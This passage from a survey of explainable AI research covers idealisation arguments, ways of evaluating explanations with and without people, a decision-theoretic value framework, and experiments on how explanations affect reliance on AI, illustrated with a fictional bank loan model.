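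Rudin's point is harder to answer. Suppose the bank replaces its formula with a neural network that gives the same scores, except that each late payment subtracts two points instead of one for anyone who earns less than 25,000 euros. The old formula is an inaccurate description of this network, but it still predicts every approval and refusal correctly. Applicants below that income get fewer than 2.5 points for income, so one late payment is enough for a refusal under either rule, and if they have no late payments, their scores are the same. If the bank only needs approvals and refusals, it might as well use the formula, as Rudin's argument implies.

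The two models are no longer interchangeable if the bank also offers small loans to refused applicants who score at least 1. Someone with an income of 20,000 euros and one late payment would get an offer under the formula, which gives her a score of 1, but not under the network, which gives her 0. The formula is still a good explanation of who gets the full loan, but it is a poor replacement for the network.

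Rudin's argument is also weaker against local explanations. A LIME explanation only has to match the model near one applicant, so the bank would still need the original model to produce an explanation for the next one. But the applicant may not know how far her explanation applies. Afroogh and colleagues warn that explanation models tend to be less accurate near the boundary between decisions, where the difficult cases are.

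### Which simplifications are acceptable?

Scientists also explain complicated things with models that they know to be false. Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, uses this to answer what he calls the rationalisation objection. Critics argue that methods such as LIME compute something different from the original model and sometimes disagree with it, so they offer rationalisations instead of understanding. Fleisher accepts both facts but denies that the conclusion follows. His standard example is the ideal gas law:

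$$PV=nRT$$

Here *P* is the pressure of a gas, *V* its volume, *n* the amount of gas, *T* its temperature and *R* a constant. The law treats molecules as if they took up almost no space and did not attract one another. No real molecules are like that, but a student who learns the law gains some understanding of why a balloon expands when it gets warmer.

Philosophers call such deliberate distortions idealisations. Fleisher gives three signs that a distortion is a useful idealisation rather than a mistake: it makes the model simple enough to understand, it marks factors as unimportant by setting them to an obviously false value such as zero, or it leaves out some real influences so that people can focus on another. Biologists, for instance, have used a model of an infinite population that reproduces asexually to explain why vampire bats feed blood to other bats whose hunts failed. These assumptions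 are far from true, but they remove the effects of chance and make it easier to see how sharing benefits bats in the long run.

Fleisher finds all three signs in LIME. It fits a simple linear model, treats the influence of unimportant inputs as zero, and concentrates on small changes, the ones an applicant is most likely to be able to make. He concedes that a model can be simple and wrong, so it also needs the usual scientific support, such as accurate predictions. He admits that many current uses of explanation methods may lack that support, because the methods often disagree with one another. His argument therefore shows that a simplified explanation can provide understanding, but not that any particular LIME explanation does.

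Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, looks for a way to tell good simplifications from deceptive ones. She contrasts the gas law with a 2021 Dutch model of nitrogen pollution. To save computation, the model assumed that nitrogen from roads spread only 5 kilometres, while nitrogen from farms travelled much further. This assumption put a disproportionate share of the blame on farms and later had to be dropped. To explain the difference, Sullivan draws on the philosopher Michael Strevens, who holds that a simplification may distort only what makes no difference to the thing being explained.

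Physicists can check whether the gas law meets this standard. A more accurate equation, called the virial equation, adds a series of corrections:

$$\frac{PV}{nRT}=1+\frac{B}{V/n}+\frac{C}{(V/n)^2}+\cdots$$

The coefficients *B*, *C* and so on depend on temperature and account for interactions among molecules. At low pressure the volume per unit of gas, *V*/*n*, is large, so the corrections almost vanish, leaving the ideal gas law. At high pressure the corrections matter, and physicists know to use another law. But an applicant with a LIME explanation usually doesn't know where it stops working, although the bank could find out by running more invented applications through the model.

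Whether a distortion matters also depends on the question. The old formula's mistake about low earners doesn't affect who gets the full loan, but it does affect who gets a small one. Suppose the network also deducts two points from everyone in a certain district, and the bank's simplified explanation leaves this out. The omission doesn't matter when explaining the score of an applicant who lives elsewhere, but a regulator looking for discrimination would miss the most important fact about the model.

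Strevens's standard is stricter here than Fleisher's, which allows an explanation to leave out real influences that are not of interest. A bank could claim that its applicants are not interested in the district rule, but Strevens's standard would still require it to mention the rule when explaining a refusal that the rule had caused. The stricter standard is safer when the explainer has something to hide. Sullivan applies it and concludes that the leading feature attribution and counterfactual methods are prone to failed idealisations, and she suggests remedies. Her conclusion is compatible with Fleisher's because she criticises current methods, while he defends simplification in principle.

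### Understanding the model and understanding the world

Someone who can follow the bank's original formula may still not know whether late payments really lead to default. In earlier work, Sullivan called this kind of ignorance "link uncertainty", because it concerns the link between a model and the phenomenon it is supposed to represent. According to Boge, a philosopher of science, her view is that AI models can provide predictions without an understanding of the world because it is uncertain how they connect to empirical evidence.

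On this view, not knowing how a model works inside can matter less than not knowing how its predictions relate to the world. Suppose a network recognises skin cancer in photographs, and doctors have good independent evidence that a mole's appearance indicates cancer. They can connect the network's outputs to what they know about the disease, even though nobody can follow its arithmetic. A bank using the transparent loan formula can follow the arithmetic, but if it has no evidence linking late payments to default, it can't connect the formula's outputs to any such knowledge about borrowers.

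Boge thinks Sullivan's view does not go far enough, because AI systems have a further kind of opacity that even highly complex computer simulations lack. Fleisher objects that researchers might discover which features of the world a network tracks but find them too complicated for people to understand.

People in different roles need to know different things. An applicant who wants to challenge a loan refusal needs to know what the model counted against her. The officer also needs evidence that those factors predict default among similar customers. The developer needs both, because an accurate explanation of the model can still be misleading about the world. Afroogh and colleagues describe a loan model that uses age, which has no direct relationship with default, to remove the effects of age from other inputs that do predict it. An explanation that lists age as important would be correct,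 but a developer might wrongly conclude that older or younger people are worse borrowers.

### Explanation as communication

Whether an explanation is good also depends on what the listener already knows. Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard (2025), in *A Communication-First Account of Explanation*, imagine that Bob asks Alice why she is so tanned, and she replies that she was just in Rome. The explanation is good if Bob can infer that Rome was sunny and that she spent time outside, but poor if he knows that it rained there all week or already knew about her trip. Similarly, "because of your two late payments" may be all that one applicant needs to hear, but it tells nothing new to another who already knew about them and wants to know why they outweighed her income.

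In *Mind the Gap!*, Keenan and Sokol (2023) draw on the sociologist Niklas Luhmann to take this idea further. They argue that communication succeeds when the recipient can accept or reject new information with enough confidence for the situation, even without perfect understanding. They reject the view that an explanation is a package of information passed from a system to a person. They complain that researchers took up the finding that people like counterfactual explanations but mostly neglected the finding that people want a dialogue. An applicant who reads that she has two late payments may want to reply that one of them was on time, and a list of SHAP values gives her no way to do so.

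Luhmann's theory also implies that different parts of society will understand the same explanation differently. To a bank's accountants, "two late payments" describes a financial risk, while a lawyer may ask whether it is a lawful ground for refusal.

But if confidence were the only test, a fluent chatbot that invented reasons for refusals could pass it. Harding and colleagues would rule this out by also requiring that an answer to a "why" question identify a real cause. They cite an old example about a man who takes birth control pills. Learning about the pills would make it less surprising that he is not pregnant to someone who did not know that men cannot become pregnant, but the pills are not the reason. The loan officer can still choose which real causes to mention. If the applicant already knows how the bank calculated her score of 1, the officer can tell her about the cut-off of 2.

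## How is understanding measured?

Operationalising understanding means turning it into something researchers can measure. Researchers can base tests on the abilities that Speith and colleagues list, such as asking a loan officer to predict the model's next output or find a case it got wrong. Many use easier measures instead, either computing a score for the explanation without human participants or asking people whether they feel they understand. An explanation that does well on one of these measures can do badly on another.

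### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, complained that researchers largely relied on the idea that "you'll know it when you see it". They proposed three levels of evaluation, which researchers still use:

- **Application-grounded evaluation** involves real people doing the real task. Loan officers might decide applications with and without explanations.
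- **Human-grounded evaluation** involves people doing a simplified task. Volunteers with no background in lending might predict what the bank's model will decide.
- **Functionally grounded evaluation** involves no people. A researcher computes some property of the explanation, such as the length of a rule.

The cheaper levels depend on more assumptions. The volunteers' results are useful only if predicting the model resembles the officers' work in relevant ways, and rule length is a useful measure only if people understand shorter rules better. *Rethinking Model Evaluation as Narrowing the Socio-Technical Gap* (Liao and Xiao, 2023) calls such stand-ins proxy tasks and proxy metrics.

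Doshi-Velez and Kim wanted researchers to check simpler measures against people's performance on real tasks. They thought computed scores were most appropriate for kinds of explanation that had already been tested successfully with people, but also accepted them for immature methods and where experiments would be unethical. They imagined a large table with a row for each real task and a column for each explanation method, where each cell recorded how well people performed. Researchers could use it to learn which simple measures predict performance on real tasks, but every cell would require its own experiment.

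### Scores computed without people

Many computed scores are meant to measure how faithful an explanation is to the model. In a deletion test, a researcher removes the input that the explanation ranks highest, runs the model again and records how much the output changes.

The imaginary bank's applicant has an income of 60,000 euros and no late payments. SHAP gave her income a value of +2 and her late payments +1. To "delete" an input, the researcher replaces it with the average. With the average income of 40,000 euros, her score falls by 2, and with the average of one late payment, it falls by 1. The explanation passes because the input it ranks higher has the larger effect.

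Deletion tests can mislead. If a model approves anyone with either a high income or large savings, deleting one of them will not change the result for an applicant who has both, so each will look irrelevant. Researchers can reduce this problem by deleting several inputs one after another without restoring them. Deletion can also create impossible cases. For example, replacing a 60-year-old's age with an average of 40 might produce a 40-year-old who has worked for 38 years. The model's response to such a case may reveal little about how it treats real applicants.

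In *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022) list many other computed scores. A researcher can scramble the model's parameters and check that the explanation changes, since an explanation that stays the same cannot depend on what the model learned. Some heat maps, which are meant to show the parts of an image that drove the output, closely resemble the results of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines. A viewer could easily mistake those outlines for the model's reasons. Researchers can also test an explanation method on a model they already understand, or check whether similar cases get similar explanations.

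Another common score compares the explanation with what a knowledgeable person would expect. This measures plausibility, which Nauta and colleagues warn against confusing with faithfulness. LIME's explanation of the newsgroup classifier would have scored badly because it listed irrelevant words, even though listing them made it useful.

Besides costing little, computed scores let researchers compare thousands of variants of a method and repeat the same test exactly. Some researchers also argue that a method may score poorly in user studies for accurately showing a network's strange behaviour, because people prefer simple explanations that match their expectations.

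No computed score can establish that anyone has understood an explanation. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) compare an explanation to a signal. They argue that producing one is not enough because someone must also confirm that people received it and understood it correctly.

### Asking people whether they understand

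The easiest way to involve people is to ask for their opinion. *Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018) defines explanation satisfaction as the degree to which users feel they understand the system. Its proposed rating scale covers qualities such as sufficient detail, completeness, usefulness and trustworthiness.

People often overestimate how well they understand things, even everyday objects. In 2002, the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood devices such as zips and flush toilets. The participants then tried to write out, step by step, how each device worked, and rated their understanding lower afterwards. Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth. A loan officer who has seen a model refuse hundreds of applications, each time with a chart of reasons, may similarly feel that she knows how the model works until she tries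 to write down its rule.

An explanation can make people feel they understand without giving them any information. *What Does Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Actually Tell Us?* (Sokol and Vogt, 2024) cites a well-known experiment in which a stranger asked to jump the queue at a photocopier. For small requests, people agreed about as readily when the reason was empty ("because I have to make copies") as when it was real. The experiment measured compliance, not understanding, but an applicant might be just as easily satisfied by a letter saying the bank refused her "because the application did not meet our criteria".

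Ratings of trust are also unreliable. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) cites an experiment by Lakkaraju and Bastani in which people trusted a biased model almost ten times more when misleading explanations hid its bias than when truthful ones revealed it.

The questions can also be poor. Suh and colleagues found that many studies just asked people whether a method was explainable, or had them choose between the new explanation and an obviously worse one, such as one with grammatical errors.

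Ratings cannot replace a test of what people can do, but they can help predict whether officers will read the explanations. They are also the obvious way to find out whether an applicant feels the bank treated her with respect.

### Predicting what the model will do

In forward simulation, a person predicts the model's output on a new input. A loan officer might study explanations of the model's decisions on twenty past applicants and then receive the file of someone who earns 50,000 euros and has three late payments. If she has learned the model's formula, which subtracts the number of late payments from income in tens of thousands of euros, she will calculate 5 − 3 = 2 and predict an approval. Her prediction is correct if it matches the model's decision, even if the model is wrong about the applicant.

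People can predict a model's outputs well without understanding the model. If a bank's model approves 90% of applicants, an officer who always predicts approval will be right 90% of the time. If the model is usually correct, an experienced officer can predict most of its outputs by working out the correct decision herself. Researchers therefore need a comparison group without explanations and some test cases that the model gets wrong. If they explain the test case itself, they must make sure the explanation's wording does not give away the output.

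Doshi-Velez and Kim also describe counterfactual simulation, in which a person sees an input, the output and an explanation, and says what change would produce a different output. In a related test, the researcher changes an input and the person predicts the effect. These tests come closer to measuring the understanding needed by a refused applicant, who wants to change the result.

A person can pass some tests of understanding by rote. If a loan applicant was told that an income of 40,000 euros would have secured the loan, she only has to repeat it. A better test would use a combination that was not in the explanation, such as an income of 35,000 euros and one late payment. Her score would then be 3.5 − 1 = 2.5, so the bank would approve her.

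Someone who passes all these tests may still miss the model's mistakes, because recognising when it has wrongly refused a loan also takes some knowledge of borrowers.

### Spotting errors and doing the real task

Researchers can measure error-spotting by counting how many of the AI's wrong recommendations people reject. They also have to count how many correct recommendations people reject, because a loan officer who rejected every recommendation would catch every error. Performance on the real task, such as the share of loan applications decided correctly, reflects both.

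Doshi-Velez and Kim consider performance on real tasks strong evidence of success because it directly tests what the system is for. They recommend comparing the AI's explanations with ones that people write. However, such experiments are expensive, and their results can be hard to apply elsewhere because they depend on the participants' skill, the AI's accuracy and the difficulty of the cases, as well as on the explanations.

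Buçinca and colleagues tested whether measures that are easier to use produce the same results as the real task. In their experiments, a simulated AI predicted whether fat made up at least a certain percentage of the nutrients on a plate of food. Its predictions were correct for 75% of the plates. One kind of explanation showed four other plates that the AI had classed as similar, and the other listed the main ingredients it had identified. Participants who received explanations saw each kind for half of the 24 plates.

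In one experiment, 183 people saw the true fat content and an explanation, and predicted the AI's answer. In the other, 102 people judged the fat content themselves. Of these, 65 received recommendations with explanations, 19 received recommendations alone, and 18 had no help from the AI.

| Result | Predicting the AI's answer | Judging the food |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation that most people preferred | Similar plates (62%) | Ingredient list (63%) |
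| Explanation that most people trusted more | Similar plates (58%) | Ingredient list (65%) |
| Correct answers with similar plates | 64% | 78% when the AI was right, 63% when it was wrong |
| Correct answers with ingredient lists | 64% | 81% when the AI was right, 48% when it was wrong |

People preferred the similar plates when predicting the AI's answers, but preferred the ingredient lists in the real task. They predicted the AI equally accurately with both explanations, so their accuracy did not indicate that similar plates would help them catch more of its errors. Ratings from the real task did not indicate this either. People trusted the ingredient lists more, although they were worse at catching errors with them, and reported understanding the AI about equally well with either explanation.

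Buçinca and colleagues attribute the difference to mental effort. People predicting the AI's answer must study the explanation, while people judging the food can simply accept the recommendation. Participants in the prediction task found ingredient lists more demanding, so those judging the food may have skipped checking them. In a smaller study, 11 people judged the food while thinking aloud, and 8 of them preferred similar plates, as people had in the prediction task. Talking about the explanations probably made them pay more attention.

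The prediction task also shows that simulation scores are hard to interpret. The true fat content was on the screen, so participants could have matched the AI about 75% of the time by ignoring the explanations and always giving the correct answer. They matched it only 64% of the time.

Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results. But both covered a single subject area and used a simulated AI and online workers who had little at stake. The experiments show that easy measures can make the wrong explanation look better, but not how often this happens.

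### How often do researchers test explanations on people?

Nauta and colleagues examined 312 papers that introduced explanation methods at twelve leading computer science conferences between 2014 and 2020. A third of the papers offered only examples that looked convincing. About 58% included a quantitative evaluation, and 22% a user study. Only 23% of the papers with user studies, or about 5% of all the papers, tested the method on experts in the relevant field. Papers that relied on examples alone became less common over time, but the share with user studies stayed at around 20%.

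Suh and colleagues arrived at a much lower figure. They found 18,254 papers on explainable AI in Scopus, a database of research publications, and searched the titles and abstracts for terms suggesting that people had taken part in an evaluation. They read the 253 papers that remained and found that only 128, or 0.7% of the original total, had tested an explanation method on people. Some of the others claimed that their method was explainable by design and so needed no test.

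The true share is probably higher than 0.7%. The search covered phrases such as "user feedback" and "human evaluation" but left out "user study", a common name for this kind of research. It would have missed the food experiments, because their abstract contains none of the required phrases. The total also includes papers that use explanations to make scientific discoveries, and Suh and colleagues accept that these probably don't need broad testing on people.

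Even if the 0.7% estimate were ten times too low, the share of papers that tested their methods on users would be only 7%. Nauta and colleagues' count is more reliable for leading conferences because they reviewed each paper's main content. They found that nearly four in five papers introduced a method without testing it on users.

The tests researchers do run are often weak. Of the 128 papers Suh and colleagues identified, 13 did not report how many people took part. Others relied on two or three experts, and many used students even though the intended users were specialists such as doctors or pilots.

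### What is an explanation worth?

Even a well-run experiment can be hard to interpret. If explanations fail to improve loan officers' decisions, the explanations may be bad, the officers may already have noticed everything useful in the files, or the files may contain nothing useful. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Hullman, Guo and Ustun, 2025) proposes a framework for telling these possibilities apart by comparing real people with an ideal reasoner who makes the best possible use of the available information.

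To apply it, a researcher specifies the actions a person can take, the possible states of the world, how likely each state is, and the payoff for each action in each state. For a loan officer, the actions might be following or overriding the AI, and the states might be that the AI is right or wrong. If a correct decision scores 1 and an incorrect one 0, the average payoff is the share of correct decisions.

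The ideal reasoner knows how often each pattern of evidence goes with each state and always chooses the action with the highest expected payoff. With evidence *V*, the reasoner's average payoff is

$$R_V=\mathbb{E}_{v}\Bigl[\max_a\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[u(a,s)\mid V=v\bigr]\Bigr]$$

Here *a* is the action, *s* the state, *u* the payoff and 𝔼 an average. The reasoner picks the best action for each piece of evidence *v*, and *R*<sub>V</sub> is the average payoff over all cases. Without evidence about individual cases, the reasoner can only choose one action for all of them, which gives the baseline *R*<sub>∅</sub>.

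Hullman and colleagues use these payoffs to define three quantities for researchers to estimate, which statisticians call estimands:

$$\begin{aligned}
\Delta_{\text{theoretic}}&=R_X-R_{\varnothing}\\
\Delta_{\text{complementary}}&=R_{H\cup X}-R_H\\
\Delta_{\text{behavioural}}&=B_{\text{with}}-B_{\text{without}}
\end{aligned}$$

*X* stands for the details of the case, *H* for the person's own judgement about it, and *B* for the average payoff that real people achieve with or without the explanation.

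The theoretic value is how much an ideal reasoner gains from the details of each case. If it is small, the task is a poor test of explanations, because even ideal use of those details would improve decisions little. The complementary value is how much the details add to the information already in people's own judgements. The behavioural value is how much explanations actually improve decisions in an experiment, and it is negative if they make decisions worse.

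Researchers can calculate the theoretic and complementary values before showing anyone an explanation. Hullman and colleagues give the example of an estate agent who estimates house prices. For an ideal reasoner, knowing when a house was built, its number of bedrooms and its building material was worth 24.2% in average percentage error. If the reasoner already had a person's price estimate, the same details were worth only 9%, because the estimate reflected much of the same information.

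### Why an ideal reasoner needs no explanation

The theoretic and complementary values use the details of the case because the explanation itself is worth nothing to an ideal reasoner who has those details and the prediction. In symbols, with *Ŷ* for the prediction and *Z* for the explanation,

$$R_{X\cup\hat Y\cup Z}=R_{X\cup\hat Y}$$

Methods such as SHAP compute the explanation from the inputs and the prediction. A reasoner with unlimited ability to calculate could do the same, so seeing the explanation would not help it tell apart any cases it couldn't already tell apart. Hullman and colleagues prove this using a theorem by the statistician David Blackwell, which implies that processing evidence cannot make it more useful to an ideal decision-maker.

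The result assumes that the reasoner can see all the inputs. An officer who sees only the recommendation might learn from an explanation that the applicant has two late payments. The result also assumes that the explanation contains no outside information. A written rationale mentioning that the applicant's employer is about to close could help even an ideal reasoner.

People may benefit from explanations because they use information imperfectly. Some draw the wrong conclusions from a long loan file, and a short list of the inputs that mattered may make the evidence easier to use. Others have accurate beliefs but act on them inconsistently. They can compare the model's reasons with their own knowledge to decide whether to trust the model in a particular case. Someone who knows nothing about lending could not make that comparison, and would benefit more from knowing how likely the model's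 recommendation is to be right.

### How much of the possible gain do people achieve?

Suppose the bank's AI recommends approving or refusing each of 100 applicants. Sixty of them look ordinary, and the AI is right on 57 of these (95%). The other 40 have something unusual in their files, such as income from abroad, and the AI is right on only 13 of these (32.5%). As before, overriding a wrong recommendation gives the right decision.

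| Applicants | Correct if the officer follows the AI | Correct if she overrides it |
|---|---|---|
| 60 ordinary | 57 | 3 |
| 40 unusual | 13 | 27 |
| All 100 | 70 | 30 |

An officer who never looks at the files does best by following the AI every time, which gives 70% correct decisions. An officer who used the files ideally would follow the AI for ordinary applicants and override it for unusual ones, which gives 57 + 27 = 84%. The theoretic value is the difference, 14 percentage points.

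Suppose that real officers get 70% right without explanations and 74% with them. The behavioural value is 4 points, which is 29% of the 14 points available. Comparing 74% with a perfect score would overestimate how much the explanations could have achieved, because even an ideal reader could not do better than 84%.

The complementary value depends on what the officers notice for themselves. Suppose they flag half of the unusual files and none of the ordinary ones, and the AI is equally accurate on the unusual files they flag and the ones they miss. An ideal reasoner who saw only the flags would override the AI on the 20 flagged applicants and get an average of 13.5 right. For the other 80, the reasoner would follow the AI and get 57 + 6.5 = 63.5 right. The total is 77%, so the full files add another 7 points.

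Even with explanations, the officers do worse than this 77%. They are not fully using what they have already noticed, so the bank might gain more by encouraging them to act on their doubts than by improving the explanations.

The behavioural value can exceed the theoretic value. If officers began at 60%, below the simple policy of always following the AI, and explanations raised them to 76%, they would improve by 16 points but still be 8 points short of the ideal reader. The baseline also depends on how the researcher defines the actions. If the choice were between approving and refusing, the simple policy would be to treat all applicants the same way, which might get far fewer than 70% right.

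### Can every purpose be scored?

Hullman and colleagues apply their framework to several purposes besides decision support, including helping applicants overturn a refusal and helping developers debug a model. In each case, someone has to specify what counts as a good result, but some reasons for wanting explanations are hard to express as a payoff. For example, the explanations from the bank that truthfully explained its refusals without changing any outcome would have a behavioural value of zero, even if the bank treated its applicants better than its rival did.

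Readers raised similar objections to Jessica Hullman's blog post *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?* One noted that a radiologist who is responsible for her decisions may refuse to use an accurate system that she cannot review. The framework could account for this if researchers counted the decisions of doctors who reject the system as well as the decisions of doctors who use it.

In another reader's example, which is harder to accommodate, an AI counsellor correctly predicts that a student is likely to regret studying physics and advises her against it. When it explains that the physics department mistreats women, she enrols anyway out of indignation. Measured by her expected regret, the explanation has made her decision worse, but she may care about more than avoiding regret.

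Hullman agreed that a fuller account should cover cases in which researchers may have specified the decision problem wrongly. Hullman and colleagues acknowledge in the paper that past data may help little with some decisions, such as whether to invest in an unusual start-up, and that other decisions are highly individual. If only the payoffs are in doubt, researchers can calculate the theoretic value under many payoff rules and report the lowest result. Hullman and colleagues leave the remaining cases to future work. But Hullman doubted that such cases explain why so much research on explainable AI has vague aims. In her view, researchers struggle to state clear goals even for tasks they consider suitable for optimisation.

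## Do explanations help people in experiments?

In most experiments, people make better decisions with an AI system's recommendation than without one, but explaining the recommendation adds little. Some explanations have made people accept more wrong recommendations. A few seem to have helped people catch them, and researchers are still working out why.

### The first experiments

Much of the doubt about explanations goes back to work published between 2019 and 2021. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) ran a series of experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. Some saw how the model computed its estimate, and others saw only the estimate. Those who saw the workings of a model with few inputs were better at predicting its output, but they did not follow its estimates more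 closely. Seeing the workings also made people worse at correcting the model's large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in. The models were simple linear formulas, so the result is a reason for caution about inherently interpretable models as well as post-hoc explanations.

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal and colleagues (2021) paired people with an AI about as accurate as they were, so that each could in principle make up for the other's mistakes. Working with the AI improved people's accuracy, but adding explanations did not improve it further. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendations, whether they were right or wrong.

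Even an explanation that contains no information can win trust. Eiband and colleagues (2019) adapted the photocopier experiment to software, using a prototype that recommended food. They divided thirty people into three groups, which received no explanation, a real one or an empty one. The empty explanations produced about as much reported trust as the real ones. Each group had only about ten people, so this was only a first indication.

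Professional training offers limited protection against misusing explanations. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur and colleagues (2020) observed 11 data scientists and surveyed 197 more about explanation tools, including SHAP. Many trusted the tools too much, and few could accurately describe what the charts showed.

### Following good advice and catching bad advice

If an explanation leaves accuracy unchanged, people may have ignored it, or they may have followed the AI more often both when it was right and when it was wrong, so that the gains and losses cancelled out. To distinguish these possibilities, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, measured agreement and error recovery. Agreement is how often a person gives the AI's answer when it is correct. Error recovery is how often a person gives the correct answer when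 the AI's answer is wrong.

Together with the AI's own accuracy, the two rates determine the person's accuracy:

$$\text{accuracy}=p\,A+(1-p)\,R$$

Here *p* is the share of cases the AI gets right, *A* is agreement and *R* is error recovery. In the earlier example of 100 loan recommendations, the officer with convincing explanations had 95% agreement (76 of 80) and 5% error recovery (1 of 20), so her accuracy was 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 5% = 77%. With the error-revealing explanations, her agreement was slightly lower, at 92.5%, but her error recovery was 80%, so her accuracy was 90%.

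People with perfectly calibrated reliance would score 100% on both agreement and recovery. In practice, people score much higher on agreement, partly because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough.

### Visual puzzles and logic questions

Cohen and colleagues ran three experiments with university students, who earned money for each correct answer. In the first, 27 students solved up to 16 visual puzzles, each a grid of shapes with one panel missing. They answered each puzzle first on their own, then after seeing the AI's answer, and again after seeing an explanation. For half of the session, the explanation was a few lines of text by the language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and for the other half it was a heat map of the parts of the image that most influenced a different model's output, a neural network trained on such puzzles.

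The explanations made students more confident in their answers but no more accurate. Accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when students saw the AI's answer, and was 48.8% after they saw the explanation. Their average confidence, on a scale from 1 to 5, was 3.66 at first, 3.61 after the AI's answer, and 3.81 after the explanation.

The explanations also did not help students when the AI was wrong. In those cases, the share of correct answers was 33.7% both before and after the explanation. When the AI was right, the share fell slightly, from 64.8% to 62.0%. Students' initial confidence did affect how much they relied on the AI. Those who rated their confidence at 1 switched to a conflicting AI answer 81.8% of the time, compared with 35.9% for those who rated it at 5.

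In the second experiment, Cohen and colleagues divided 100 students into five groups of 20 and gave each student ten hard puzzles, chosen so that the AI was right on six and wrong on four. One group worked without AI. The other four saw the AI's answer, either alone or with a written explanation, a heat map, or the probability that the model assigned to each of the eight options. Students without AI got 24.6% right, and the four groups with AI got between 53.5% and 60.5%. The differences among those four groups were small enough to be due to chance. No group did much better than the 60% a student would have scored by copying the AI's answers.

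The third experiment used logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. Eighty students, again in groups of 20, answered ten questions each with help from ChatGPT-5, which was right on six. Each group saw ChatGPT's answer in one of four forms: alone, with its own written explanation, with an explanation by human experts, or with probabilities. The table shows these results alongside those of two groups from the second experiment.

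| Task and type of help | Agreement | Error recovery | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles: AI's written explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% |
| Puzzles: probabilities | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
| Logic: answer alone | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Logic: AI's written explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Logic: experts' explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Logic: probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

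In the logic experiment, the AI's written explanations produced the highest agreement (89.2%) and the highest recovery (47.5%), though students still failed to correct more than half of the AI's errors. Accuracy was therefore 0.6 × 89.2% + 0.4 × 47.5% = 72.5%, which is 24 percentage points higher than with the answer alone. About 16 of those points came from students following the AI more often when it was right, and 8 from correcting it more often when it was wrong.

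The puzzle results lean the opposite way but are inconclusive. Each group saw only 80 wrong AI answers in total. Students with written explanations corrected 13, the fewest of any group, while students with probabilities corrected 30. Differences this large across the groups would arise by chance about 5.5% of the time, just above the usual 5% cutoff, so the puzzles do not establish that written explanations make students less likely to correct errors.

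The experiments also do not establish why the explanations worked for the logic questions. Cohen and colleagues suggest that words suit verbal arguments better than spatial patterns, but the two tasks also involved different AI models, and the explanations may have differed in quality. The instruction to ChatGPT-5 may also have helped, because it asked for a sentence or two about each of the four options. A student could therefore notice that the description of a rejected option fitted the argument better than the AI's choice did, a clue that the bare answer did not give her.

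Probabilities were little help with the logic questions because ChatGPT-5 often gave very high probabilities to its wrong answers. Its probabilities were more spread out on the puzzles, and Cohen and colleagues used them to test a simple rule on the answers they had already collected. The rule took the AI's answer if the probability of its first choice exceeded that of its second by more than ten percentage points, and otherwise kept the student's. It would have been right 69.5% of the time, more often than any real group was on the puzzles.

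### Doctors and a biased model

The participants in those experiments were students, most with no special knowledge of the task. Experts might get more from an explanation, because they can compare it with what they know. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour et al., 2023) tested this in an experiment with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants.

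The clinicians read real cases of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether each had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. According to Axios' *AI guardrails can fall short in health care* (2023), their baseline accuracy was 73% on two cases without AI. They then saw six cases with AI predictions, three of them from models that the researchers had deliberately biased. One of these models tended to predict pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over. The Hospitalist reports that 226 clinicians received explanations with the predictions and 231 did not.

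The explanations were heat maps laid over the patient's chest X-ray. With a biased model, they highlighted features irrelevant to the diagnosis, such as low bone density in older patients or body fat in overweight ones. The table gives the change in accuracy from the baseline, in percentage points.

| AI model | Prediction alone | Prediction with heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
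| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The biased predictions lowered accuracy to 61.7%. With heat maps it was about 64%, an improvement that Healthcare Dive notes was not statistically significant. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had meant the faults to be obvious and had expected clinicians to notice them and stop relying on the model.

Clinicians knew that bone density is not a sign of pneumonia, but they also had to understand what the heat map meant, as Jabbour explained in Malcom and Smith's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. A highlighted region shows where the model found something, but not what it found. A busy doctor may not realize that the model is using bones to estimate age, or may assume that it has detected something she cannot see. The study was also limited because the participants were younger than the average clinician and answered a survey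 without a patient in front of them.

Heat maps added little in a smaller experiment where nobody had tampered with the model. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes how 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time working alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a heat map. The gain from the prediction was statistically significant, but the further gain from the heat map was not.

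Written explanations did better in an experiment with 101 American radiologists. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave each radiologist 20 cases with scans. A control group worked alone, and three other groups each received one type of GPT-4 output: a diagnosis, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than the control group and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw the diagnosis alone.

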